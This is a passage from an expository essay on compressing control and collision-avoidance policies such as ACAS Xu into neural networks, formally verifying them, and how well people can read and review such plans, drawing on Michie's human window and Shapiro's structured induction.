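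Training at scale hasn't changed Ginsberg's arithmetic, but he was too pessimistic about chess. The network of Ruoss and colleagues plays strongly without a search program, so it is an approximate universal plan for a task that clearly benefits from thought. His objection still partly holds. The network makes mistakes that Stockfish avoids by searching, and it can't use extra time because it does a fixed amount of computation per move.

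Schoppers's idea of a cache describes this network well. Training compressed Stockfish's estimates into a network with one weight for every 57 estimates. Engineers have also replaced a table of collision-avoidance advice for aircraft with neural networks. Chapman was right that the counting argument fails when a problem has structure. He thought finding that structure was most of the work of designing a system like his, and training now does much of it automatically. He also doubted that activity needs plans, but the Sokoban network developed plans without anyone programming them, so reacting and planning were less opposed than the debate suggested.

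The regularities in Schoppers's plans are written out, so a reader can see that a rule about x covers every block. Training can produce similar regularities in a network, but they are encoded somewhere in the weights, where a reader can't readily see them.

### A predictive controller in two kilobytes

In control engineering, both the full plan and a compressed version are sometimes small enough to store, so researchers can compare them directly. In model predictive control, a controller uses a model of the machine to work out the best actions for the next several steps, carries out the first one, and repeats the calculation. These repeated calculations can be too slow for cheap hardware. For many linear systems, engineers can instead solve the problem for every state in advance. The solution divides the states into flat-sided regions, each with a linear formula for the action, but the number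 of regions can grow exponentially with the number of steps the controller looks ahead.

Karg and Lucia (2018), in *Efficient Representation and Approximation of Model Predictive Control Laws via Deep Learning*, simulated two one-kilogram masses connected by springs to each other and to the walls on either side. The controller pushes one mass with a force of up to half a newton to bring both to rest, and it must keep their positions and speeds within limits. Looking seven half-second steps ahead produces 2,317 regions. Karg and Lucia trained a network with six layers of six units on 25,952 examples from this exact solution, and compared it with other approximations over 10,000 simulated runs:

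| Representation | Memory (kB) | Extra time to come to rest |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solution, 2,317 regions | 691.9 | – |
| Regions for a shorter look-ahead, formulas refitted | 431.8 | 2.0% |
| Regions for a much shorter look-ahead, formulas refitted | 38.3 | 11.3% |
| Polynomial | 2.00 | 40.7% |
| Network with one layer of 43 units | 2.02 | 12.5% |
| Network with six layers of 6 units | 1.93 | 1.5% |

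The six-layer network consists of 247 numbers and uses 0.28% as much memory as the exact solution. It runs in 1.6 milliseconds on a low-cost microcontroller. In another example, a network for balancing a pendulum on a cart cut the memory from 444.7 to 4.77 kilobytes, but the system took 3.8% longer to settle.

The exact solution has a short description because all 2,317 regions follow from one optimisation problem, which a few dozen numbers describe. A short program could regenerate the regions from those numbers, but it would be slow. The network is also small and runs fast, but it only approximates the solution. Karg and Lucia also proved that deep networks can represent such solutions exactly, but the depth in their construction grows with the number of regions in the functions that make up the solution, so an exact network might not save any memory.

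Unlike lossless compression, which preserves a policy's action in every state, lossy compression changes some actions. The average change is a poor guide to where those changes are. Karg and Lucia trained their networks to minimise the average squared error over the examples. By that measure, an error of one newton, the force's full range, in a single example counts no more than an error of 0.006 newtons in every example. Training can therefore leave large errors in rare states. If a policy has only a few possible actions, errors are also likely near the boundaries between regions with different actions, because a slight shift in a boundary switches the action there.

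When the original policy goes right up to a limit, an arbitrarily small error can break that limit, as Li and You (2026) point out in *ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control*. Karg and Lucia could prevent excessive force by clipping the network's output, but not excessive positions or speeds. Their network stayed within all the limits from 97.7% as many starting states as the exact solution did for the masses, and 95.1% as many for the pendulum. The simple region of starting states they found with no failures in their tests covered only 70.5% and 53.3%, respectively, of the states from which the exact solution was safe. A user could not infer these failures from the 1.5% increase in the masses' settling time.

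Li and You keep the network's actions within limits by training it to copy a slightly more cautious policy. If the limit is 0.5 newtons and the training examples never exceed 0.49, an error of up to 0.01 newtons can't break the limit. They also give the first explicit bounds on how wide and deep a network must be to copy a predictive controller with guarantees on its behaviour. These bounds don't depend explicitly on the number of regions, which suggests that such a policy is less complicated than its region count implies.

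In *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026) build the margin into the original controller. They treat the network's error as a disturbance, like a gust of wind, and design a controller that stays safe and stable under any disturbance up to a given size. They then have to guarantee that the network's error never exceeds that size. The error is guaranteed to be small everywhere if neither the controller's output nor the network's can change too fast from one state to the next, and every state is close to a training example where the network closely matches the controller.

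The method requires a lot of data. In a system with four state variables, like the simulated chemical reactor on which Alsmeier and colleagues tested it, halving the distance between examples takes about 16 times as many examples. With ten variables, it would take about a thousand times as many. The safety margins can also grow with the number of steps the controller looks ahead, and in extreme cases they leave the controller with no permissible action.

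## A collision-avoidance table replaced by neural networks

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu) gives unmanned aircraft turn instructions when another aircraft gets too close. Researchers have stored an early version of its policy as a table of more than two gigabytes, as a folded version of that table, and as neural networks a thousand times smaller. The networks later became a popular test case for software that proves facts about neural networks, so researchers know a good deal about their mistakes.

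ACAS Xu belongs to ACAS X, a family of systems designed to replace the collision alarms on today's airliners. ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, advises pilots to climb or descend.

### From a model of flight to a table

ACAS Xu describes an encounter with seven numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. Once a second it issues one of five advisories. "Weak left" and "weak right" mean a turn of 1.5 degrees per second, "strong left" and "strong right" mean 3 degrees per second, and "clear of conflict" means that no avoiding turn is needed.

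Nobody wrote rules for choosing among these. The designers wrote a model of how the two aircraft might move, with penalties for collisions and for disruptive alerts, and a computer derived the policy by dynamic programming. This method gives each advisory a in each state s a score Q(s, a), which starts at zero. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, give the calculation for simplified systems of the same kind:

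Q(s, a) ← R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′).

R(s, a) is the immediate reward, with penalties as negative rewards. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ comes next, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. The sum is over all possible next states, and the maximum is over the advisories in each one. The computer repeats the calculation until the scores settle. The best advisory in a state is the one with the highest score.

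For ACAS Xu, the resulting table took up hundreds of gigabytes. According to *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Lopez and colleagues, 2016), the designers made it 180 times smaller by removing states in areas where the scores vary smoothly. That left 120 million states with five scores each, or 600 million numbers, which take up 2.4 gigabytes at four bytes per number.

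A phone can hold that much, but certifying new computer hardware for aircraft is slow and expensive, so the designers wanted a system that would run on old hardware. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) estimate that anything under 120 megabytes would be small enough.

A table of only the best advisory for each state would have fit, since three bits for each of the 120 million states comes to 45 megabytes. But the system also needs the scores, because its sensors are imprecise and it has to consider several possible states at once. For each advisory, it multiplies the score in each possible state by that state's weight and adds up the results. Suppose there are two possible states, with weights of 60% and 40%. Weak left scores −1 in the first and −10 in the second, while strong left scores −2 and −3. The totals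 are −4.6 for weak left and −2.4 for strong left, so the system chooses the strong turn, although the weak one is better in the more likely state. The system also combines scores when there are several intruders.

### Folding the table

Julian, Lopez and colleagues first tried "origami compression", which uses the table's symmetries to shrink it. They split the table into 25 smaller ones, one for each pair of previous and new advisories. For each combination of positions, headings and speeds, they found the lowest score over all times to loss of vertical separation, subtracted it from the scores, and stored it separately. Many of the 25 resulting tables were then nearly the same. Others matched after a reflection, because turning right to avoid an intruder on the left is the mirror image of turning left to avoid one on the right. A program compared each pair of tables and kept a single copy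 of those that differed by less than a chosen tolerance.

A higher tolerance gives a smaller table with more errors. The researchers tested four folded versions and a neural network in 1.5 million simulated encounters, weighted by how likely each encounter is. In a near mid-air collision, the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

| Representation | Size | States with a different best advisory | Near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters | Chance of an alert |
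|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original table | 2.4 GB | – | 1.546 | 55.5% |
| Folded, 15 distinct tables | 812.6 MB | 0.34% | 1.545 | 55.5% |
| Folded, 8 distinct tables | 492.6 MB | 0.36% | 1.545 | 55.6% |
| Folded, 7 distinct tables | 446.9 MB | 5.98% | 1.296 | 65.3% |
| Folded, 1 table | 172.7 MB | 11.61% | 1.554 | 62.6% |
| Neural network | 2.4 MB | 2.07% | 1.272 | 53.1% |

Folding down to eight tables cut memory use by about four fifths with almost no other effect. With seven tables there were fewer near-collisions, but only because the system alerted more often. Even the smallest version was too big for the old hardware, and it raised unnecessary alerts.

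### Training a network on the table

The network has seven inputs, one for each number that describes the encounter, and five outputs, a score for each advisory. It has six hidden layers and about 600,000 weights and biases, a thousandth as many numbers as the table. Training took four days.

Engineers usually train such a network to minimise the mean squared error of its scores. That worked badly here because the two best advisories often have almost the same score. Suppose the table gives strong left −10.0 and weak left −10.2. A network that predicts −10.15 and −10.05 is off by only 0.15 on each score, but it would wrongly choose weak left. A network that predicts −9.85 and −10.35 has the same squared error and would still choose strong left.

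Julian and colleagues therefore used an asymmetric loss, which increases the penalty when the network scores the best advisory too low or any other advisory too high. The increase is four times as large for the best advisory, to balance the four others. In states where the table advised a turn, this network gave the same advice 90–94% of the time, compared with 72–74% for a network trained with ordinary squared error.

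The network's best advisory differed from the table's in about 2% of states, or roughly 2.5 million. In simulations, the network still had 18% fewer near mid-air collisions than the table, gave fewer alerts and reversed its advice less often. The researchers think this is because the table uses the nearest stored state, so its advice changes in jumps, while the network's output varies smoothly. In one encounter, the network called for a left turn slightly earlier than the table did, and the aircraft passed safely in front of the intruder. With the table, the aircraft turned too late, tried to go behind the intruder instead, and came too close. However, the simulated encounters emphasised near misses, and the researchers cautioned that the network might not alert less often than the table in a broader range of traffic.

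The network disagreed with the table in nearly six times as many states as the eight-table version did, yet it had fewer near-collisions. The number of disagreements is therefore a poor measure of how safe a copy is. Size alone doesn't explain the network's accuracy. In the 2018 paper, decision trees of up to 100 megabytes, about 40 times the network's size, gave different advice from the table in more than 6% of states.

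### Forty-five small networks

A single large network was too slow. It took about 50 times as long as a table lookup, and with up to 30 intruders the aircraft's computer would have to run it hundreds of times a second. Julian and colleagues solved this by training 45 separate networks, one for each pairing of one of five previous advisories with one of nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation. Only one network runs for any given state, and each is about a fiftieth the size of the single large one.

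In the version that most later researchers have studied, each network has five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 units, and five outputs. The first hidden layer has 5 × 50 weights and 50 biases, or 300 numbers. The other five hidden layers each have 50 × 50 weights and 50 biases, or 12,750 numbers altogether. The output layer has 50 × 5 weights and 5 biases, or 255 numbers. The total is 13,305 per network and 598,725 for all 45, which again comes to 2.4 megabytes.

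The first set of small networks was less safe than the table. In 10 million simulated encounters, it had 1.846 near mid-air collisions per 10,000, compared with 1.472 for an updated table. One cause was a penalty for declaring an encounter over while the aircraft are still on course to pass too close. This penalty makes the scores drop abruptly at the edge of a region. A network's output is continuous, so the networks blurred the edge and made errors elsewhere as well. Julian and colleagues removed the penalty from the training data and calculated it separately with a few lines of geometry.

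The asymmetric loss had also caused a problem by widening the gap between the scores of the best advisory and the next best. The running system adjusts these scores, for example to stop a strong turn from ending too early, but with the wider gap the adjustments often failed to change the networks' choice. The researchers retrained the networks to account for the adjustments. The final version had 1.451 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters, slightly fewer than the table, and ran 3% faster. Its advice changed direction somewhat more often (3.1% against 2.7%).

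### Checking single decisions

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) developed a way to check a network's output for every input within a given range, not just for simulated encounters. Their program searches for an input that makes the network violate a stated property. If none exists, the property holds throughout the range.

A ReLU network is linear once every unit is fixed as on or off, so the simplex method, a standard technique for linear problems, can complete the search. But the 300 units in each network have about 2 × 10^90 such combinations. Reluplex first allows units to break the ReLU rule, then corrects them one at a time. It splits a unit into separate on and off cases only if repeated corrections fail. Splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to determine the state of all the others.

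Katz and colleagues tested ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks. Six held in every network they checked. For example, if an intruder is close ahead and coming straight toward the aircraft, the networks never output "clear of conflict". One property held in 41 networks, and the search ran out of time on the other four. A search for strong turns when the aircraft are far apart in height also ran out of time.

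The other two properties failed. Katz and colleagues had expected that "clear of conflict" would never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower, but it did in 35 networks. They decided that this was acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. The last failure was a real error. With a large difference in height and "weak left" as the previous advice, one network could recommend something other than continuing the turn or ending it. The table did not do this, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. (Reluplex itself used rounded arithmetic, so its proofs were not completely rigorous.)

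### Checking whole encounters

A network can pass these tests and still steer an aircraft into a collision within the next minute. Julian and Kochenderfer call such properties "only sanity checks", because safety also depends on how the aircraft move and what the network advises next.

*Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019) accounts for possible later advisories in the properties it checks. It uses VerticalCAS, a highly simplified system loosely based on an early prototype of ACAS Xa. An advisory is acceptable if the aircraft could follow it for a second and still escape by switching to a stronger or opposite one. Reluplex searched for states where the network gave an unacceptable advisory although an acceptable one existed, and found them in 3,957 of 42,032 searches, or about 9%.

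Some of the 3,957 cases were serious, such as "clear of conflict" just before a collision. Many others lay on the boundary between advice to climb and advice to descend, where the network could pass only by switching at one exact point. An approximation can't be expected to do that. The method also treated slightly too many states as unsafe. Not all of the cases are therefore dangerous faults, but they include faults that simulation could easily miss.

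Julian and Kochenderfer calculated every state that an aircraft could reach by following the networks' advice. They proved that VerticalCAS and a similar system for turns would prevent near mid-air collisions if the aircraft moved within narrow limits. For example, the proof for the system for turns assumed that both speeds were fixed and the intruder flew straight. When they let the pilot of the VerticalCAS aircraft respond up to three seconds late, near-collisions became possible because the network kept reversing its advice while the pilot was still acting on an earlier advisory. A rule against repeated reversals solved this problem.

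Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the 45 ACAS Xu networks are safe over their full range of speeds. They assumed favorable conditions, in which the sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed every advisory instantly and exactly, both aircraft kept a constant speed, and the intruder flew in a straight line.

The method works backward from a collision. It divides all the near-collision states into 1,267,200 small groups by position, heading, speed, previous advisory and whether the aircraft's vertical separation is changing. For each group, a program calculates where the aircraft must have been a second earlier and runs the networks to check whether they would have given the advice that leads to that group. It then keeps stepping back, one second at a time. If the path leads back to a point outside the system's range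 of 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles), an ordinary encounter can end in a collision. To keep the number of cases finite, the program rounds each state before giving it to a network.

The program usually found a collision in less than a minute. Bak and Tran then ran the same encounters with the original, unrounded networks, and the aircraft still collided. In one case, a slow aircraft began to turn as soon as a fast intruder came into range but could not get out of the way. In another, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path, but the networks turned it back into danger.

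For comparison, Bak and Tran ran random simulations under the same generous assumptions. With both aircraft at the same height, 1.5 million simulations produced about 17 collisions on average. When the difference in height changed during the simulation, there was about one collision in 20 million simulations. Someone who ran a million or two of this second kind could easily have concluded that there was no problem.

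Many of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried again with the aircraft's own speed limited to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. This time they proved the rounded system safe, checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. But those speeds are about 1,100 to 1,300 kilometres per hour, faster than an airliner cruises. Just below that range, at 964 feet per second, the unrounded networks allowed another collision.

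We can't tell from these results how much of the danger comes from compression. Bak and Tran tested the networks but not the original table, and no advice would help a slow aircraft if the system detected the intruder too late.

### What the table offered a reviewer

Nobody could have reviewed the table properly by reading it. Reading its 120 million states at one per second would take 3.8 years without a break, and the reader would see only scores, without the reasons for them. A single entry also doesn't determine what the aircraft will do, because the system combines the scores of several states and then adjusts them.

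The table was still a complete list, so a program can check every entry and quickly answer a question such as "does the table ever advise a strong turn when the intruder is far above?" But Reluplex took 50 hours to prove that just one of the 45 networks reports "clear of conflict" whenever an intruder on a particular range of headings is far enough away. Engineers can also correct a bad entry in the table without changing the others. Correcting a network locally is harder because each weight affects its output in many states. When Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen deleted some of the weights in their large network, its advice changed in scattered places throughout the policy.

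A table can be unsafe even if all its entries can be listed. In *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, Irfan, Julian and colleagues (2020) compared the table from an early prototype of ACAS sXu, a version for small drones, with networks that compressed it from 2 gigabytes to 792 kilobytes. At one fixed pair of speeds, with exact turns and an intruder that flew straight, they proved that the networks would keep the aircraft at least 1,000 feet apart horizontally when they lost vertical separation. For the table, they could prove only 781 feet. When they allowed both aircraft's turn rates to vary by 0.2 degrees per second, they could not prove either policy safe. The true distances may be larger than these proven minimums, so the results don't establish that the networks are safer. But they suggest that compression can change some of a policy's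 advice without making the policy less safe.

Rounding a network's inputs can make it possible to list every case again. Bak and Tran remark that a network with rounded inputs "behaves like a large lookup table". If the program rounds positions to 500 feet, all positions in the same 500-foot square become the same input, so the network gives the same advice for all of them. The number of different inputs is then finite, and a computer can find the advice for each by running the network. This doesn't require analysing the weights, so the method works for a network of any size or type.

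This implicit table is over ten times as large as the original. The system's range contains about 46,000 squares of that size. With 240 headings, 11 speeds for the aircraft and 12 for the intruder, each network has about 1.5 billion possible inputs, compared with 120 million states in the whole original table. Nobody has to store these inputs, and the checking program calculates only those that might lead to a collision. Rounding slightly reduces performance, because the network can no longer respond to differences smaller than the rounding.

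### What the standard uses and what regulators require

Neural networks have replaced the table in research prototypes, but not in the certified system. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) write that ACAS Xu relies on large certified lookup tables containing the exact decision logic used in operation. The American standard for ACAS Xu, DO-386 (RTCA, 2020), is 1,935 pages long and still current. Its European counterpart, *ED-275 Vol. II* (EUROCAE, 2020), describes the algorithms for tracking intruders and choosing advisories. The US Federal Aviation Administration had already accepted the table-based approach for airliners when it issued its technical standard for ACAS Xa in February 2020, according to committee minutes (RTCA, 2020).

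In 2020, a joint report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the company Daedalean found that using neural networks in safety-critical aircraft systems was technically feasible. Aviation Today (2021) reported on a second study, which set out a development process with separate checks on the training and on the finished network as it will run on the aircraft. The study also covered the kinds of explanation that different people involved in certification would need.

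Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) explain that EASA's guidelines call for proof that a system has no critical gaps across the conditions in which it is supposed to work, and that engineers still have no standard method for providing this proof. *Verification of Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Lookup Tables* (2021) similarly argues that network approximations of the ACAS Xu tables cannot be certified for aircraft unless someone exhaustively verifies that they are safe. Such a check should find gaps like the collisions Bak and Tran reported.

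One way to meet this demand is to keep part of the table. Pagetti (2023) describes a hybrid in which networks of about 3 megabytes replace 4 gigabytes of tables, with a safety net that takes over wherever the networks copy the tables badly. The networks handle most of the states, so this backup can be small, but its designers must first find every state where it has to take over.

Boniol and colleagues avoid the problem by compressing the tables into binary decision diagrams, which give exactly the same answers as the tables in every case. A binary decision diagram is a chart of yes-or-no questions about the bits of the input, in which branches that lead to the same results are stored only once. Like origami compression, it exploits repetition in the table. A program can therefore analyze the whole policy without allowing for errors in the compressed copy.

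## What a person needs in order to review a plan

A program can check a plan stored as a table of 120 million states or as a diagram of questions about individual bits, but a person who has to approve the plan learns little from either. Legibility covers several abilities that researchers can test separately, and a representation can give a reader one without the others.

### Following, predicting, explaining and finding faults

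A reader can follow a decision if they can work out by hand what the policy does in a particular situation. They can predict the policy if, after studying it, they can say what it will do in a new situation without doing the whole calculation. They can explain a part of the policy if they know what it is for, such as keeping a robot away from the stairs. They can find a fault if they notice the policy doing something it shouldn't.

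Reviewers mainly want to find faults, but they are unlikely to find many unless they can also follow the policy's decisions, predict them, and understand what each part is for. A reviewer who can only follow decisions has to check situations one at a time, while one who can predict them can skip most situations and concentrate on the surprising ones. Knowing what a part is for also helps reviewers notice steps that don't serve that purpose.

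A reader can follow any one decision in the folding network's huge decision tree but can't predict the action at a nearby position. Researchers could explain one part of Leela's chess network, the look-ahead, but could not predict the network's moves, because later layers sometimes overrode the look-ahead.

*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes testing people's understanding of a policy by giving them a state and an explanation and asking which action comes next. In a harder version, people predict the next several actions, or the action the agent would rate worst. The paper also suggests having people pick the agent's goal from a list. These questions have right answers, unlike questions about how satisfied people are with an explanation.

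Zhang, Guo and colleagues ran a test of this kind with 29 people, using a simulated rescue team (*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, 2025). A medic treats victims and an engineer clears rubble, and either may prefer exploring rooms to rescuing people. They trained a decision tree to copy these agents' behaviour. For each decision, they took the path through the tree, which is the list of conditions that led to the action, and had a language model turn it into an explanation. Participants watched an agent, predicted its next action, read an explanation, marked any false statements in it, and predicted again.

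With these explanations, participants' odds of a correct prediction were about four times as high as with none, and they did about as well as with explanations by a human expert. Their odds were 18 times as high as when they read the path itself written out in words. Together, these figures suggest that people predicted the next action less well after reading the path than with no explanation, even though the path lists every test behind the current action.

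Participants couldn't tell which explanations contained false statements, and the errors they marked had no significant relation to the actual errors. Some also accepted explanations that they knew didn't match the agent's strategy, because the explanations might have been true of a different agent. So people who had become better at predicting the agents were still poor at finding faults. However, the faults were in the explanations, not the policy, and the participants were university students with no special training in review.

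*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) also found that explanations can improve prediction. Participants saw a map on which a team of agents had failed a task, read which conditions the team had not met, and answered a question about a second map. They did better with these explanations than with ones that described each agent separately. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) uses a task closer to a reviewer's, in which non-experts have to identify what in an agent's surroundings caused it to do something undesirable.

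### The human window

Long before these studies, the British AI researcher Donald Michie distinguished between understanding a program and being able to carry it out. *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, by van Emden and Vellino, explains his idea with the chess endgame of king and queen against king and rook.

One program for this endgame contains only the rules of chess and a procedure that searches every line of play to the end. It is short and easy to check for correctness. But nobody could run it in their head, because most positions are many moves from the end and people can hold only a few moves in short-term memory. Michie called such a program intelligible to humans but not executable by them.

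Another program is a table of the best move in every position. Anyone could use a printed copy by looking up the position, as they would a name in a telephone directory. But the table doesn't explain how a move helps to win, so a person could follow it without understanding why it works.

Other programs lie between these extremes. A designer can shrink the table by finding features shared by all the positions that have the same move, and replacing their entries with a rule. Or a chess expert can divide the endgame into stages, each with its own goal, such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board. The program then only has to search as far as the next goal.

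As programs rely less on search and more on memory, they become easier for people to execute, but eventually people can no longer understand them. Michie's human window is the range where people can both execute and understand a program. He wanted designers to find out whether a task has such a window and, if it does, to keep their program within it so that human experts can monitor it.

Van Emden and Vellino add an economic argument. Full search needs a lot of processing and a table needs a lot of memory, but at either extreme a designer can greatly reduce the larger requirement by slightly increasing the other. In an idealised market, the cheapest computer that can play the endgame would therefore run an intermediate program, so using concepts saves money. This is a good reason to avoid the extremes, but it does not show that the cheapest intermediate program would be readable.

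Van Emden and Vellino leave neural networks out of their comparison, but neural networks make this gap obvious. The chess network of Ruoss and colleagues needs far less memory than a table of all chess positions and far less calculation than a full search. It falls between these two extremes, but nobody can understand its 270 million weights or do its arithmetic by hand. A program in the human window also has to use concepts that people already have or can learn.

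### Two masters against a table

In 1977, Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories brought a table for this endgame to a computing conference in Toronto. It had about 4 million entries and gave perfect play for both sides. The side with the queen can win from all but a few starting positions, and chess masters can normally do so against any human opponent. The organisers invited Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence champion, and the Canadian champion Lawrence Day to demonstrate the win against the table's defence. Michie, quoted by van Emden and Vellino, reports that they failed despite many attempts.

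The two masters then wanted to know the main ideas behind the defence. Thompson could not tell them, and the table contained only positions and moves. Reading its 4 million entries at ten seconds each would have taken about 11,100 hours, or 5.6 years of full-time work, and the reader would still have had to work out the ideas alone.

A master would also have been unreliable at finding faults. Van Emden and Vellino note that an optimal move may look wrong to a master. A reviewer who marked every strange move as a fault would have flagged good moves, but would have missed real errors after learning to trust strange moves.

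### The Hoogovens steel mill

Operators at a steel mill had much the same problem. A hot-strip mill turns slabs of steel into thin sheet by passing them through a series of rollers, each of which must run faster than the one before. Wrong speeds can bring the line to an expensive stop. In the 1970s the Dutch company Hoogovens began controlling the rollers by computer and kept its operators as supervisors, who could override the computer if they suspected something was about to go wrong.

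The operators couldn't make sense of what the line did under computer control. Van Emden and Vellino write that the operators were tempted to intervene when the system was working as intended and, once they had learned to hold back, failed to intervene when they needed to. *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems* (Shapiro, 1983), a doctoral thesis on work done with Michie at Edinburgh, adds that productivity dropped abruptly in 1975 and fell below that of mills with traditional controls. An 18-month study found that the operators did not fully understand the theory behind the control programs. It recommended displays that would help them predict the mill's performance and understand the computer's decisions, instead of showing only the current state.

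This is a single case with no controlled comparison, so we can't tell how much of the loss came from poor understanding. But the operators clearly needed to predict what the system would do when it was working properly, because otherwise they couldn't tell whether a surprising change of speed was a fault.

### An endgame divided into named parts

Shapiro tried to produce a program within the human window. He chose an endgame in which White has a king and a pawn on a7, one step from becoming a queen, and Black has a king and a rook. The program decides whether White, with the move, is winning. It judges positions but doesn't choose moves, so it is only part of a plan. Judging these positions is difficult even for strong players, and Shapiro knew of no written method for doing it.

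There are 209,718 legal positions, of which 129,825 are won for White. Shapiro described each position by 36 features, such as whether White can safely capture the rook. Many positions have the same values for all 36, so only 3,196 different combinations occur.

He then used ID3, a program by Ross Quinlan that builds decision trees from examples. ID3 starts with a few examples, builds a tree that classifies them correctly, and tests the tree on all the others. It adds some of the tree's mistakes to the examples and builds a new tree, repeating the process until there are no mistakes left. 175 of the 3,196 combinations were enough to produce a tree that classified every position correctly. A complete description of the policy would also have to include the code that calculates the features, because the machine needs it too.

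Trees built this way can be correct and still mean nothing to a chess player. ID3 picks whichever feature best separates the examples, whether or not the resulting order of questions makes sense to anyone. Gaines's *Structured and Unstructured Induction with EDAGs* quotes Michie on how chess experts reacted to one such tree. He said it was "just a total blackout" to them, without even occasional glimmers of sense.

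In Shapiro's alternative, structured induction, a person first divides the problem into smaller ones. White can usually promote the pawn and win unless something delays the promotion, so most of the subproblems are kinds of delay. In a double attack, for example, the pawn becomes a queen, Black's rook checks White's king along the line it shares with the queen, and when the king steps aside, the rook takes the queen behind it. Other delays occur when White's king is in check or on the promotion square.

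Each subproblem has a name and its own small tree, which ID3 builds from examples that people supply. No tree uses more than seven features, and the code for a feature should fit on one screen. Higher trees use the answers from lower trees as features. The top tree is short enough to state in a sentence: White wins if it can safely capture the rook, and otherwise wins unless Black controls the promotion square, White is in stalemate, or one of the named delays works.

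| | Hierarchy of named subproblems | Unstructured trees |
|---|---|---|
| Examples needed | 61 | about 175 |
| Size | 108 nodes in 9 trees | 95.6 nodes on average (50 trees) |
| Cost per position (kilobyte-seconds) | 0.135 | 0.114 |
| Correct positions | All | All |

The readable version was therefore slightly larger, and the unstructured trees used 15.5% fewer resources to run on average, measured by memory multiplied by time. In the simpler endgame of king and pawn against king, however, the readable hierarchy used 23% fewer resources than the average of 128 unstructured trees, although the most efficient of those trees still used fewer. In these two endgames, the readable version's resource use was never much higher.

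The hierarchy also contains information that the examples lack. Shapiro gave ID3 the 61 examples without the hierarchy and had it build 66 trees. The trees were larger, averaging 154 nodes, and classified only 72% of positions correctly, compared with 62% for always answering "won".

### Which faults the experts found

Shapiro's program could print the reasons for each answer in English, such as a double attack that delays the promotion, which made it easier to correct. After about four weeks of work, the hierarchy was wrong about 1,918 positions. Further training with the American chess master Danny Kopec reduced the errors to 227, then 69, then 15. A complete table of correct answers became available only after this training, and it revealed the 15 remaining errors. Shapiro used the printed reasons to help fix them in under two hours.

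The people working on the hierarchy understood it well but had missed those errors. Once a machine had found them, the readable reasons made them quick to repair. The remaining 15 positions were about one in 14,000, and a person reading nine trees is unlikely to think of checking them.

The program also gave some right answers for the wrong reasons. It correctly classified as not won two positions in which White had been checkmated, but it relied on features other than the checkmate. At first this didn't trouble the experts, because they rarely look for checkmate in this endgame. A reviewer who only compares answers would miss such a flaw, which could cause errors if someone later changed the features.

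Shapiro called a representation "brain-compatible" if a person can understand it and check it mentally against any example. By this standard, he rated the unstructured trees poor, the hierarchy built with examples from a table good, and the hierarchy built with examples from experts excellent. He concluded that people can handle trees with a single main line and no more than about seven tests. These ratings are his own judgement, and he didn't measure how well other readers could use the trees.

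### A smaller structure

In a 1995 paper, Gaines disagreed with Shapiro's ratings. He wrote that even the nine small trees are fairly hard to understand, and that combining them into one structure makes them incomprehensible. He thought the tree format was part of the problem.

Gaines's alternative is an exception directed acyclic graph (EDAG), which gives a default answer, then exceptions to it, then exceptions to those exceptions. People often state rules this way, as in "the library is open on weekdays, except on public holidays". An EDAG can state once the tests that a decision tree may have to repeat in several branches. For a different endgame, Gaines could express a large decision tree as one long sentence beginning "the game is safe unless".

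Gaines first rebuilt each of Shapiro's subproblems as an EDAG, then gave his program all 3,196 combinations of features without any subproblems. The program produced a single structure small enough to fit in one diagram. The default, "won", accounted for 1,616 of the combinations, and most of the top-level exceptions matched those in the structure built with the experts' subproblems. The match was looser for the exceptions to those exceptions, which only 53 combinations needed, and he thought chess experts would have to examine the differences.

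This structure was both compact and, in Gaines's view, comprehensible, so the two qualities can go together. Gaines also explains Shapiro's success differently, arguing that most of the experts' knowledge was in the features, which already express ideas such as a skewer threat. A program given only the positions of the pieces would not have had those ideas to work with. But Gaines's evidence for comprehensibility is no better than Shapiro's, because he also relied on his own reading and didn't test other people's. Gaines and Shapiro disagreed about the same nine trees, which is a good reason to run such tests.

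### When explanations make people worse

Under the standard Michie proposed in 1988, a learning program is weak if it only improves its own performance, strong if it also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols, and ultra-strong if it can also teach people what it has learned. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that the last requirement makes explanation an empirical question, since researchers can check whether people correctly use what they were taught.

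Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, tested this with noughts and crosses. A program learned to win and expressed its strategy as logical rules about pairs. A pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. To win in two moves, the player makes two pairs at once and leaves the opponent with none. The opponent can block only one pair, so the player completes the other. To win in three, the player makes one pair, which the opponent has to block, and then applies the two-move rule.

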